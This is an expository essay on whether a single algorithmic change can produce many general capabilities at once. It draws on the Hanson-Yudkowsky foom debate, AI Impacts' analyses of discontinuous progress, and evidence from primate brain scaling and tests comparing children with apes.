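# Can one algorithmic change produce many general capabilities at once? Evidence from human evolution and AI scaling

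## The claim, its three parts and its rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of machine that would match people across a very wide range of intellectual work, including work nobody specifically built it to do. Writers have long disagreed about how its abilities would arrive. Some expect that a single change to an algorithm could bring many of them at once, and they cite humans as the precedent. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet humans do chemistry, design aircraft and play chess, and natural selection can hardly have prepared them for each of these separately. Others expect machines to improve as most technologies have, through a long series of small steps, each useful mainly in its own field. Both sides are arguing about general capability, which means competence at many dissimilar tasks, including tasks nobody built or selected the system to do.

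Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, stated the first view most plainly in an online discussion in 2021. He wrote that the entire idea of AGI is that "multiple world-impacting sorts of things happen simultaneously". Otherwise, he argued, people would not call it general or talk about getting particle physics, pharmacology and electrical engineering together. By general intelligence he meant the ability to reason through long chains of steps and so steer a messy physical environment into a chosen state, as people do with science and technology. The opposite view is that AI will master one science after another. In that case, Bensinger wrote, AI systems would produce most of the progress in biochemistry while engineers tried for years without success to get serious results from them in aerospace. He did not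 think the AI of 2021 resembled this, but he also did not regard systems such as GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI had released in 2020, as early AGIs.

The argument goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Much of their disagreement concerned what Hanson calls lumpiness, or whether progress comes in a few big pieces or many small ones. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program with a simpler design than its predecessors, as evidence for his side. Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, granted that nuclear weapons and the origin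 of humans may have been big lumps, but he saw the usual pattern of small gains in computer science and AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky, Bensinger, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others returned to the debate and also argued about GPT-3.

### Three questions

The claim that one change gave a system many abilities at once has three parts: there was a single cause, the gain was broad, and the abilities appeared together. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. For example, a town's schools may improve in every subject over the same two years because they made forty good hires rather than a single reform. A new way of drilling arithmetic may be a single cause with a sudden effect, but raise marks only in arithmetic.

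The most direct evidence of cause is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or revert one component of a system, keep everything else fixed, and measure how far performance falls. Nobody can rerun human evolution with one gene reverted, so the human case rests on less direct comparisons. People who believe firmly in general intelligence also do not always claim a single cause for it. Issawiki's *Secret sauce for intelligence*, an entry in a personal wiki on AI safety, quotes an article from the website Arbital whose author credits human generality to some set of new cognitive algorithms, together with improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources. The author admits that nobody knows how many such things there were, and the wiki's compiler fairly remarks that this leaves open which of them helped the most.

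If developers train a system on fifty tasks, its ability to do those fifty is weak evidence of breadth. Tasks that nobody aimed at are more informative. These would include nearly all of science for humans, and any test that an AI system's developers neither trained it for nor used to choose between versions of it.

We can check whether abilities arrive together by setting a performance level on each of many tests, recording when systems first reach it, and measuring how widely the dates vary. The result can depend on the levels chosen, since systems may reach an easy level on two skills in the same month but a hard level ten years apart. Dates that fall close together also don't establish a single cause. If every field benefits from the same funding and faster chips, abilities with separate causes may still arrive at about the same time.

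### Algorithm, compute and system

Nearly all the AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are programs that turn input into output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes little by little to improve the output. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage in making a language model, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

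An algorithmic change is a change to a network's architecture (how its parts connect), learning rule (how errors change its weights), training objective (what counts as an error) or training recipe (the stages of training and their settings). More compute, more data and a larger model are not algorithmic changes, even when they improve the result.

Algorithms and hardware improve side by side in practice, so separating their effects takes some care. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this by comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. Between those years, a good but affordable computer became about eight times faster at running the program. With eight times the compute, the old version gained 189 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess strength. That was 30 or 50 per cent of the gap to the new version, depending on which of two estimates of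 the gap is used. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one. Better software therefore accounted for half of the progress or more. But this share covers eight years of software changes together, and an ablation would still be needed to measure the effect of any one of them.

The word "general" can describe either an algorithm or a trained system. A general algorithm can be used to train a separate system for each of many tasks, whereas a general system is one trained model that does many tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example of a general algorithm. The same procedure learns chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go, but each game needs its own training run and produces its own network, and the chess network cannot play Go. GPT-3 is much closer to a general system, since one set of weights translates, summarises and answers questions. Commenting some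 years later on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of it applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple standard architecture and a great deal of compute had beaten many specialised algorithms. The two cases are alike in simplicity, but the GPT case is the stronger example of breadth, because a general algorithm only makes it possible to build a system for each field. Someone must still find the data and pay for the training, which may happen years apart in different fields.

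### Four rival accounts

The one-algorithm view, or "secret sauce" view, is that intelligence rests on one or a few simple insights whose discovery would bring broad ability. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research project AI Impacts, reconstructs the case for it. The argument is that people tend to find a simple technology in few steps, perhaps one, so if the technology is also very valuable, each step must be worth a great deal. Intelligence may be simple, since evolution found it fairly quickly and the mental moves that Go requires may be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. Issawiki suggests that intelligence may be like a car, a single technology in which a firm can specialise, or like a city, a name for a great many things in which no single firm could specialise. Hanson, whom the wiki quotes, agrees that a small team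 could pull far ahead if one or two unanticipated insights sufficed, and says he disagrees with Yudkowsky about "the lumpiness and number of key insights".

Both critics and supporters of this view sometimes overlook the possibility that researchers already have the one algorithm. In that case, as AI Impacts points out, they mostly need to accumulate enough hardware to run it, and we would ordinarily expect abilities to grow gradually, even though a single idea lay behind them all.

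On the missing-gear account, the last component may be minor, but the other parts of a capable system do little without it. Issawiki's *Missing gear for intelligence* gives Yudkowsky's illustration that removing a few simple gears, which make up 2 per cent of a machine's mass, may lose far more than 2 per cent of its performance. An ablation alone would not distinguish this account from the one-algorithm view, because performance collapses in either case when the component is removed. A better test is to add the component to a much poorer system, where a deep general insight should still help but a last gear should do almost nothing. Yudkowsky saw a difficulty in applying this picture to evolution, where it cannot be literally true. Every ancestor had to work as it was, so natural selection could not build a system that was useless until its final part was added, as engineers can.

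According to the scale-threshold account, abilities appear when a system passes a certain size or amount of training, even if its algorithm does not change. A human brain might then be roughly a chimpanzee brain enlarged past such a threshold, though Bensinger does not believe that it is. AI Impacts raises an objection that applies more to machines than to brains. If extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers have every reason to buy it early, so they should already be using a great deal of it by the time they reach any given level of ability, and should not have large, easy gains left to make. The objection weakens if a new algorithm suddenly makes extra hardware more useful than before, in which case algorithm and scale both contribute to the gains.

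Hanson's own view is that intelligence has many separate parts. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He argues that most of the value of tools in general comes from the more specific ones, and he expects the same of innovations in intelligence. On this account, a chemist's skill and a lawyer's skill share little that a single discovery could improve.

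| Account | Was there one cause? | Was the gain broad? | Did the abilities arrive together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | Yes: one or a few deep ideas | Yes, including tasks nobody aimed at | Yes, if hardware is sufficient when the idea comes; otherwise gradually, as hardware grows |
| Missing gear | One small trigger, on top of many parts already in place | Yes, wherever the waiting parts were useful | Yes, soon after the last part goes in |
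| Scale threshold | Size or amount of training, with no new algorithm | Yes, if many tasks depend on the same threshold | Only if the thresholds for different tasks lie close together |
| Many separate parts | No | No: each advance helps mainly its own field | No, unless money or hardware lifts all fields in step |

The first three accounts hardly differ in the last two columns. Showing that human abilities are broad and appeared together counts against Hanson's account, but gives no reason to prefer a new algorithm to a bigger brain as the cause. Only direct evidence about the cause can do that, and it is the hardest kind to get.

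### Why a discontinuity is something else

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish many abilities appearing together from a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. It expresses the size of the jump as the years of earlier progress needed for the same improvement. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year when a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five of those years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years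 as large.

AI has supplied a modest example by this standard. AI Impacts first illustrated the definition with computer chess, where the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. Its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years' worth and dates it to 2008. The jump was in a single skill and only partly due to an algorithm, since the association had moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

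Many abilities can arrive together without a discontinuity. If a model's scores in law, chemistry and programming all climbed steadily for five years and reached a professional's level in the same month, no graph would show a break. A discontinuity can also occur without bringing many abilities. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive, yet they brought no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, let alone a range of new abilities. An important algorithm may also produce no large discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at image recognition in 2012 turned much of the field towards such networks, produced no discontinuity of more than ten years in error rates, though there were only two years of earlier competition results from which to establish a trend.

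The definition deliberately leaves out jumps from zero. When a measure goes from zero to something, as the number of scooters of a given brand does on the first day of production, there is no past rate to compare it with, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately. Bensinger's argument relies on this kind of jump. He wrote that every invention involves a jump from not having it to having it; with Microsoft Word the jump is the size of Microsoft Word, and with AGI it would be the size of AGI. AI Impacts answers that if the new thing matters, some broader and older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, ought to jump too, and that important technologies seldom seem to cause such jumps when they first appear.

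Gradual improvement may still have an abrupt effect. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island, which is a large change for the islanders. AI Impacts also has a reply to this, using the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed may jump while the value for money barely changes. The reply seems sound if manufacturers know where the threshold is, but they may well not know this for abilities that nobody aimed at.

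## How one change could improve many abilities

Yudkowsky explains the breadth of human ability by arguing that seemingly different activities, such as shipbuilding and mathematics, require much of the same mental work. In the Arbital article that Issawiki quotes, he reasons that because evolution did not improve these skills one by one, the fields must share deeper problems, or "cognitive subproblems". Whatever made our ancestors better at these subproblems would then have made them better in every field that contains them, including fields that did not exist yet.

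In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees can draw ants out of an anthill with a stick, which most people can't, but that they don't outperform humans in any branch of science. If scientific skills had nothing in common, we might expect chimpanzees to be better at some of them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. The Greek sees shipbuilding and smithing as unrelated trades, and a man who has learned to fight with a spear still has to learn the sword. Someone who knows a little neuroscience may notice that all four activities involve long plans made up of shorter routines, which some theories assign to the cerebral cortex. All four also involve correcting movements while making them, which the cerebellum handles. If these two parts of the brain are larger in humans than in chimpanzees, or run better algorithms, humans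 will be better at all four activities without having an instinct for any of them. Yudkowsky calls the example hugely oversimplified. Shipbuilding, for instance, also takes long practice and the motivation to keep practising.

Even this simplified example has two causes, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how many there really were, so his argument supports a broad gain much better than it supports a single cause. He was no more definite about machines. In the 2011 debate, he guessed that building an AI to match the brain would take about ten more insights, and "definitely not one". Later in the debate, he said that one or two might be enough for an AI to pull far ahead of everyone else.

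### How much do two tasks share?

Yudkowsky illustrates the range of possibilities with two deliberately absurd positions. One is that engineers could build a car that can drive itself if it is blue but not if it is red. The two tasks are nearly the same, so the engineers would have to add something specifically to stop the red car from driving. The other is that a machine could not play Tic-Tac-Toe without an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. A few simple rules are enough for Tic-Tac-Toe, and even Go turned out not to require general intelligence, though some people seriously expected it to.

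People argue about pairs of abilities that lie somewhere in between, such as whether an AI could be a superb engineer and still understand little about human psychology, or whether a system that makes excellent predictions could be far from one that acts on them. The comparison with chimpanzees does not answer either question, because it shows only that many human skills have something in common, not how much any two of them share.

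Yudkowsky thinks intuition usually underestimates how much different abilities rely on the same brain processes. We can see the differences between a ship and a sword but not the brain processes used to make them, and learning about those processes has tended to reveal more overlap. He concludes that we should expect more overlap than we can currently describe. But learning more about Go had the opposite effect, because people had overestimated how much general ability the game required, so intuition probably doesn't always err in the same direction.

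Hanson accepts that humans are better at all these things but explains it differently. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the key human advantage was culture, the accumulation of insights from one person to the next. Language made culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it. On this view, people are better than chimpanzees at both shipbuilding and smithing because they can inherit both skills. He also doubts that a lack of intelligence keeps chimpanzees out of the human economy. He thinks they seem bright enough for some simple jobs but, like most animals, refuse to take orders. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Kanzi, an ape who picked up remarkable skills by watching people try to teach his mother but never became a scientist.

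The two explanations are similar. If humans are ahead because they can learn from one another, then learning from others is mental work that every trade shares, so improving it would have had very broad effects. The explanations differ mainly on whether a similar improvement remains to be found. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson regarded the human breakthrough as a one-time gain from letting culture accumulate.

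The work that different abilities share might also consist of many fairly narrow parts. One reader of the debate compared the mind to a toolbox that holds a saw, a drill and other tools, rather than one tool for making wardrobes and another for making chests of drawers. Each piece of furniture requires some of these tools, so a better saw would improve many pieces, though by different amounts.

### Three simple models

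How far an improvement spreads, and when people notice it, depends on how the shared parts combine. The simplest possibility is a common factor:

score on a task = loading × g + task-specific part

Here g is a single underlying quantity that a system can have more or less of, and a task's loading measures how strongly the task depends on g. Suppose chemistry has a loading of 0.9, law 0.6 and juggling 0.1. A change that adds 10 points to g will add 9 points in chemistry, 6 in law and 1 in juggling. All three scores rise at once, but the system may still reach a professional's level in chemistry years before it does in law, either because it started closer to that level in chemistry or because chemistry has a higher loading.

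We can't tell from the formula what g is. Psychologists find a factor of this kind in people's test scores, but Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that it need not reflect any special design in the brains of high scorers. The factor could arise because abilities help one another, because people choose partners of similar ability, or because some brains have better chemistry overall. Yudkowsky agrees that studying differences among people is the wrong way to find the cause of human generality. He suggests that anyone who wanted to build the first flying machine would study how birds stay up, and would learn little by measuring which pigeons fly faster.

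A missing gear works differently. Here the weakest of the components that a task requires sets the limit:

success on a task = the lowest of a₁, a₂, … aₖ

where each a is the quality of one necessary component. Imagine a system with planning at 0.9, memory at 0.8 and language at only 0.2. Writing a legal brief requires all three, so the system scores 0.2. If engineers raise its language to 0.9, the score jumps to 0.8, and memory becomes the new limit. Explaining an operation while performing it also requires steady hands, and if those are at 0.3, the same repair lifts the score only from 0.2 to 0.3. A jigsaw puzzle requires no language, so its score does not change at all. The gain is sudden and the tasks that benefit do so together, but they are only the tasks whose other parts were ready.

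A reader replying to Hanson gave a real example, the first nuclear bomb. Many improvements leading up to it added nothing to the explosive yield on their own. Once they were all in place, the yield went from zero to the equivalent of 22 kilotons of TNT.

If a machine can't be used until it has one last component, its other abilities may be far better than necessary by the time that component arrives. For example, AI Impacts suggests that self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in every other way to go on the road. But people can often supply the missing component, which makes the machine's other abilities useful sooner. Drivers already let computers find the route, so navigation will not suddenly improve when computers take over the steering. Computers' reaction speed, however, can't help with steering while a person is doing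 it. We should therefore expect the largest jumps where people can't supply what the machine lacks.

Many tasks fall between these two models, because a weak component slows them down without stopping them. The AI writer Kaj Sotala, summarising the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction f of a group's performance depends on one capability, and that capability becomes n times better, overall performance improves by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n). When the capability improves tenfold, a task that depends on it for half its performance improves by a factor of 1.8, and one that depends on it for nine tenths improves by 5.3. However much the capability improves, the first task cannot improve by more than a factor of 2, or the second by more than 10.

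The third model applies to tasks made of many steps, all of which have to go right:

success on a task = pⁿ

where p is the chance of getting any one step right and n is the number of steps. Yudkowsky uses this arithmetic in the 2011 debate to explain why evolution has to add parts one at a time. If a piece of biological machinery needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, all ten will come together in only about 0.1 per cent of individuals.

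The formula is very sensitive to small differences in p when n is large. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of steps right and a change raises this to 99 per cent. Tests of single steps would show a useful but unremarkable gain of nine points. But the system's success rate would rise from 35 to 90 per cent on 10-step tasks, and from 0.5 to 61 per cent on 50-step tasks.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
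|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A single change could plausibly improve many abilities by letting a system notice its own mistakes. A system that gets 90 per cent of steps right at first and then catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors ends up with 99 per cent right. Checking one's work is useful in fields as different as accountancy and surgery, so the improvement could be very broad.

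However, the improvement would not appear on all tasks at once. Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 10 per cent per step, and that rate falls steadily, halving every year. Its success rate will pass 50 per cent on 10-step tasks during the first year, on 50-step tasks during the third and on 200-step tasks during the fifth. Someone who saw only the task results could easily credit these gains to three separate discoveries rather than one steady improvement. Tasks of the same length would improve together even if they came from different fields.

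Such a pattern also would not show that a single change caused it. Twenty small improvements, each removing 11 per cent of the remaining errors, would also bring the error rate from 10 per cent down to 1 per cent. The model also assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that one uncorrected error ruins the whole task. Real tasks can often succeed despite some errors, and researchers dispute how many of the sudden jumps in AI test results come from all-or-nothing scoring. But if a system cannot do one necessary step at all, its success rate will stay at zero until it gains that ability, however reliable it is at the other steps.

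### Hanson's many tools

Hanson doubts that anything as general as g or p explains most of what a capable mind can do. He thinks competence comes largely from content, meaning the many facts, routines and strategies a mind has accumulated, and much less from architecture, the mind's overall design. In the debate he asked the audience to imagine a new city in the desert with better roads, pipes and subways than New York. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city's appeal comes mostly from the many people already there doing many specific things.

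Hanson's evidence from AI was mixed. He said that Eurisko, built by Doug Lenat, was the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn. But Hanson admitted on Overcoming Bias that Lenat's next system, Cyc, contained a lot of knowledge and still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might not have enough yet, or might have the wrong kind. He also credited most AI successes to cheaper hardware, which let people run old methods with more computing power. He attributed most of the big recent successes to better ways of combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show Jeopardy!

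Yudkowsky expected an AI to collect the content it needed from the internet, where so much of it is already written down. If a learning method can absorb knowledge that easily, an AI could improve quickly and broadly even though competence consists mostly of knowledge. Language models such as GPT-3 have since learned a great deal from text by a fairly simple method, which favours Yudkowsky on this point. Hanson could still say that people took centuries to produce the text, and that a system which has read it all must then discover things nobody has written down.

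Hanson makes a broader argument from the history of innovation. He told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in 2016 that complex systems such as economies, ecosystems and large pieces of software typically improve through many small changes to details. He thinks the brain is probably similar. A new idea may let a firm make dramatic gains in one industry, but it is usually of little use in others. In a March 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that innovations vary in scope, and that a better washing machine, for example, can wash many kinds of clothes. But big, general innovations are rare, and he sees no sign that software is an exception. Large teams write broadly capable programs such as operating systems, and no single innovation makes much difference to how well the whole program works.

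In the same post, Hanson compares an AGI to a nation. One good product may change a firm's fortunes, but a nation grows fairly steadily because the ups and downs of its thousands of firms largely cancel out. An AGI would have to do nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, so Hanson expects its abilities to grow fairly steadily too. This works only if AI innovations are mostly narrow, because one improvement that helped with every task would raise all the AGI's abilities at once. So the comparison assumes an answer to the question he and Yudkowsky are arguing about.

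### The challenge to produce data

Hanson ended his post with the challenge that, if AI really is an exception, someone should be able to assemble a formal dataset of software projects and innovations and find in it a group of AI programs with unusually broad scope and unusually lumpy gains. He could then use the data to estimate the chance that one small team would produce most of an AGI's abilities.

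One of his readers replied with an example from Arimaa, a board game. The program that had recently beaten the human champion had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year, and a paper listed how much each change had contributed. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth between 25 and 35, and many were worth less. The gain was therefore spread unevenly across many changes, with the two largest supplying about 40 per cent of it, though this was a single program playing a single game.

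The closest Yudkowsky came to replying was his post on AlphaGo Zero the following year, which offered one case rather than a dataset. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and Yudkowsky took Hanson to be arguing that the need for this kind of knowledge should prevent rapid gains in AI. DeepMind discarded all of it, and the program became stronger. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he wrote that if progress had to be slow, specific to each field and dependent on parts from many suppliers, AI should not have looked like this, even before anyone had discovered what makes human intelligence general.

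Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that one large earthquake should not much change our estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, and that one large advance in AI should likewise not much change our estimate of the usual size of advances, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that Hanson could always answer that today's systems are immature and narrow, and asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

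Hanson then proposed a test using existing data. Bigger advances generally attract more citations, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He cited a study in *Science* that found citations follow the same distribution in most disciplines after dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year. He expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern too, and he later told AI Impacts that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field.

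This is a rather weak test. The common curve is roughly lognormal, with a few papers receiving many times the average number of citations, so a field can fit it perfectly and still have some very important advances. Hanson also noted that researchers may cite papers according to their rank within a field, in which case the curve would look the same everywhere even if the best paper in one field were a thousand times more valuable than the best in another. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that patent values might be a more direct measure. But neither citations nor patent values would measure how many unrelated tasks an innovation improved. Finding that out would require ablating individual innovations and testing the resulting systems across many fields.

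## What changed in the human brain and genome

Biologists have compared humans with the other living apes by counting the cells in many species' brains, giving apes and small children the same tests, and sequencing human and ape DNA. Each kind of comparison has suggested a different single cause for the breadth of human ability.

### A larger primate brain

The simplest candidate is size. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose group produced many of the counts now in use, thinks little else about the human brain is unusual. Her group reported in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain has the weight expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cerebellum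 to neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is also much the same as in other mammals. On this evidence, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, which fits the scale-threshold account.

Elephants have larger brains than humans but appear to have fewer neurons in the cortex. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. It weighed about 4.6 kilograms and held 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of those neurons were in the cerebellum, where they may process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16.3 billion in humans.

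The group concluded that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. It had earlier proposed the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, but elephants have far more neurons than humans by that measure. Humans do have more neurons than elephants in the cortex alone. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex whose averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons, and even the lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is above the elephant's. But Mortensen and colleagues (2014), using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. If that is right, a large number of cortical neurons may be necessary for human abilities but can't be sufficient.

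If size was the cause, a small change in development could have produced the larger brain. Progenitor cells first multiply by dividing in two and later begin to produce neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have prolonged growth before birth, and that extra rounds of early division gave humans a larger pool of progenitors. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and since each round doubles the pool, fewer than two extra rounds would triple it.

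But a brain of that size needs a lot of energy. Herculano-Houzel's group suspects that energy limits the brains of other apes, and that our ancestors found a way past the limit. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* attributes human brain growth to many cycles that reinforced one another, some within a lifetime and others across generations. So even if one mutation started the growth, it would have been useful only to animals that could feed the larger brain.

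### Could more capacity explain the breadth?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that a bigger brain would do new kinds of things, as well as doing what a chimpanzee's brain does somewhat better. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They believe that a genetic increase in this one quantity, probably through more densely packed neurons in the cortex, is enough to explain the abilities that distinguish humans.

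They argue against what they call silver-bullet theories, which credit human intelligence to one special skill such as grammar, imitation or reasoning about other minds. They object that a skill that explains language is unlikely to explain mathematics or tool use as well. Researchers have also tended to pick their own specialty as the crucial skill, and they can't all be right. A theory that proposes a separate adaptation for every skill could explain any result after the fact and would predict very little.

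Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that more capacity produces new abilities because some patterns can't be detected by anyone who can hold only a few items in mind. For example, the sequence ABAB repeats the pair AB, but seeing that repetition requires all four items. They tested this idea with a computer model that searches for a rule shorter than the sequence it describes. When the model could hold fewer than four or five items, there was generally no such rule, so it could only memorise each sequence. With slightly more memory, it could find rules and apply them to new cases. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four items at once.

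This would also explain why many abilities might improve together. Analogies, embedded clauses and multi-stage tool use all require keeping about four things in mind, so an animal that passed that threshold could begin to learn all of them. The threshold would be the same whether those things were words, tools or people.

There is good evidence that species differ in basic learning and memory. In one experiment, chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to learn to find the odd one out among three wooden objects with 90 per cent accuracy. Monkeys took 3,508 trials, and six-year-old children took an average of 96. In another study, researchers raised a child and a bonobo with similar training in a language of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell "put some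 water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", so he understood word order, but he had trouble with sentences that named two things to fetch, which suggests that memory was the obstacle.

General capacity also seems to affect abilities that look specialised. Children usually learn between the ages of three and five that another person can believe something false. Their ability to handle several relations at once, measured on tasks unrelated to other minds, accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related variation in their false-belief test scores.

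The theory has several weaknesses. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly, because the result varies with the task and the kind of information. Without an independent measure, researchers could explain any human advantage by saying that the task needs more capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi also call for experiments to test whether capacity causes the differences, so the case so far rests mainly on correlations and models. The gap between humans and chimpanzees varies with the task. After a year of practice, chimpanzees recalled the positions of five numerals flashed briefly on a screen about as well as people did, but with six numerals they scored 65 per cent and people scored 80.

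Another problem is that human capacity is partly acquired. The word "aunt" lets someone treat a set of family relations as one item, and chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" also become better at comparing relations. A six-year-old has had years of language and teaching that a chimpanzee has not, so differences between them reflect both inborn capacity and what learning has added to it. MacLean (2016) similarly distinguishes how accumulated culture has affected human thinking from how humans became so cultural. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) disagrees with Cantlon and Piantadosi, attributing human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities and not to raw computational capacity. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people need enough memory to have much to share.

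### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If evolution had improved every mental ability at once, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose this age because the children could walk and talk but had not learned to read or started school. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans in a care centre in Indonesia.

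Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward while the experimenter moved the cup hiding it, choosing the larger of two quantities, or telling from a rattling sound which cup was full. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, or recognising what a person had tried and failed to do.

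| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social tasks overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children scored about the same as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire their other abilities. On this account, the inherited change was narrow, and its effects became broad only as children learned from the people around them. Broad abilities in adults therefore don't show that the inherited change was broad.

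The averages hide large differences between tasks. The social learning score comes from only three trials but counts for a third of the social total. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. The children did no better than the apes at pointing to a cup to get a hidden reward. They did clearly better on three of the four causal tasks but tied on causality overall, partly because only 23 per cent of them managed to use a stick to pull in a reward, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. Each participant had only one try at the stick task.

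Herrmann and colleagues offered another interpretation of the children's lead on those three tasks. Humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts and intentions, which would be a broader improvement than a purely social one. They also found that children were better than apes at holding back an impulsive response, and that in all three species individuals who could do this scored higher on the physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi count such self-control as part of general capacity, so this finding gives their view some support.

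They can also explain the very large gap in social learning. Someone who learns by watching must keep up with the demonstrator, whereas an animal experimenting alone can stop and repeat a step. They argue that watching therefore demands more capacity. But they acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested this by comparing how fast different species learn alone and from others.

The ages of the children and apes make it hard to decide between the two theories. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, and they expect the main growth in capacity to come after that. They would therefore expect a child of two and a half to be close to a chimpanzee on many tasks. The apes were also much nearer to adulthood than the children, with the chimpanzees averaging ten years old.

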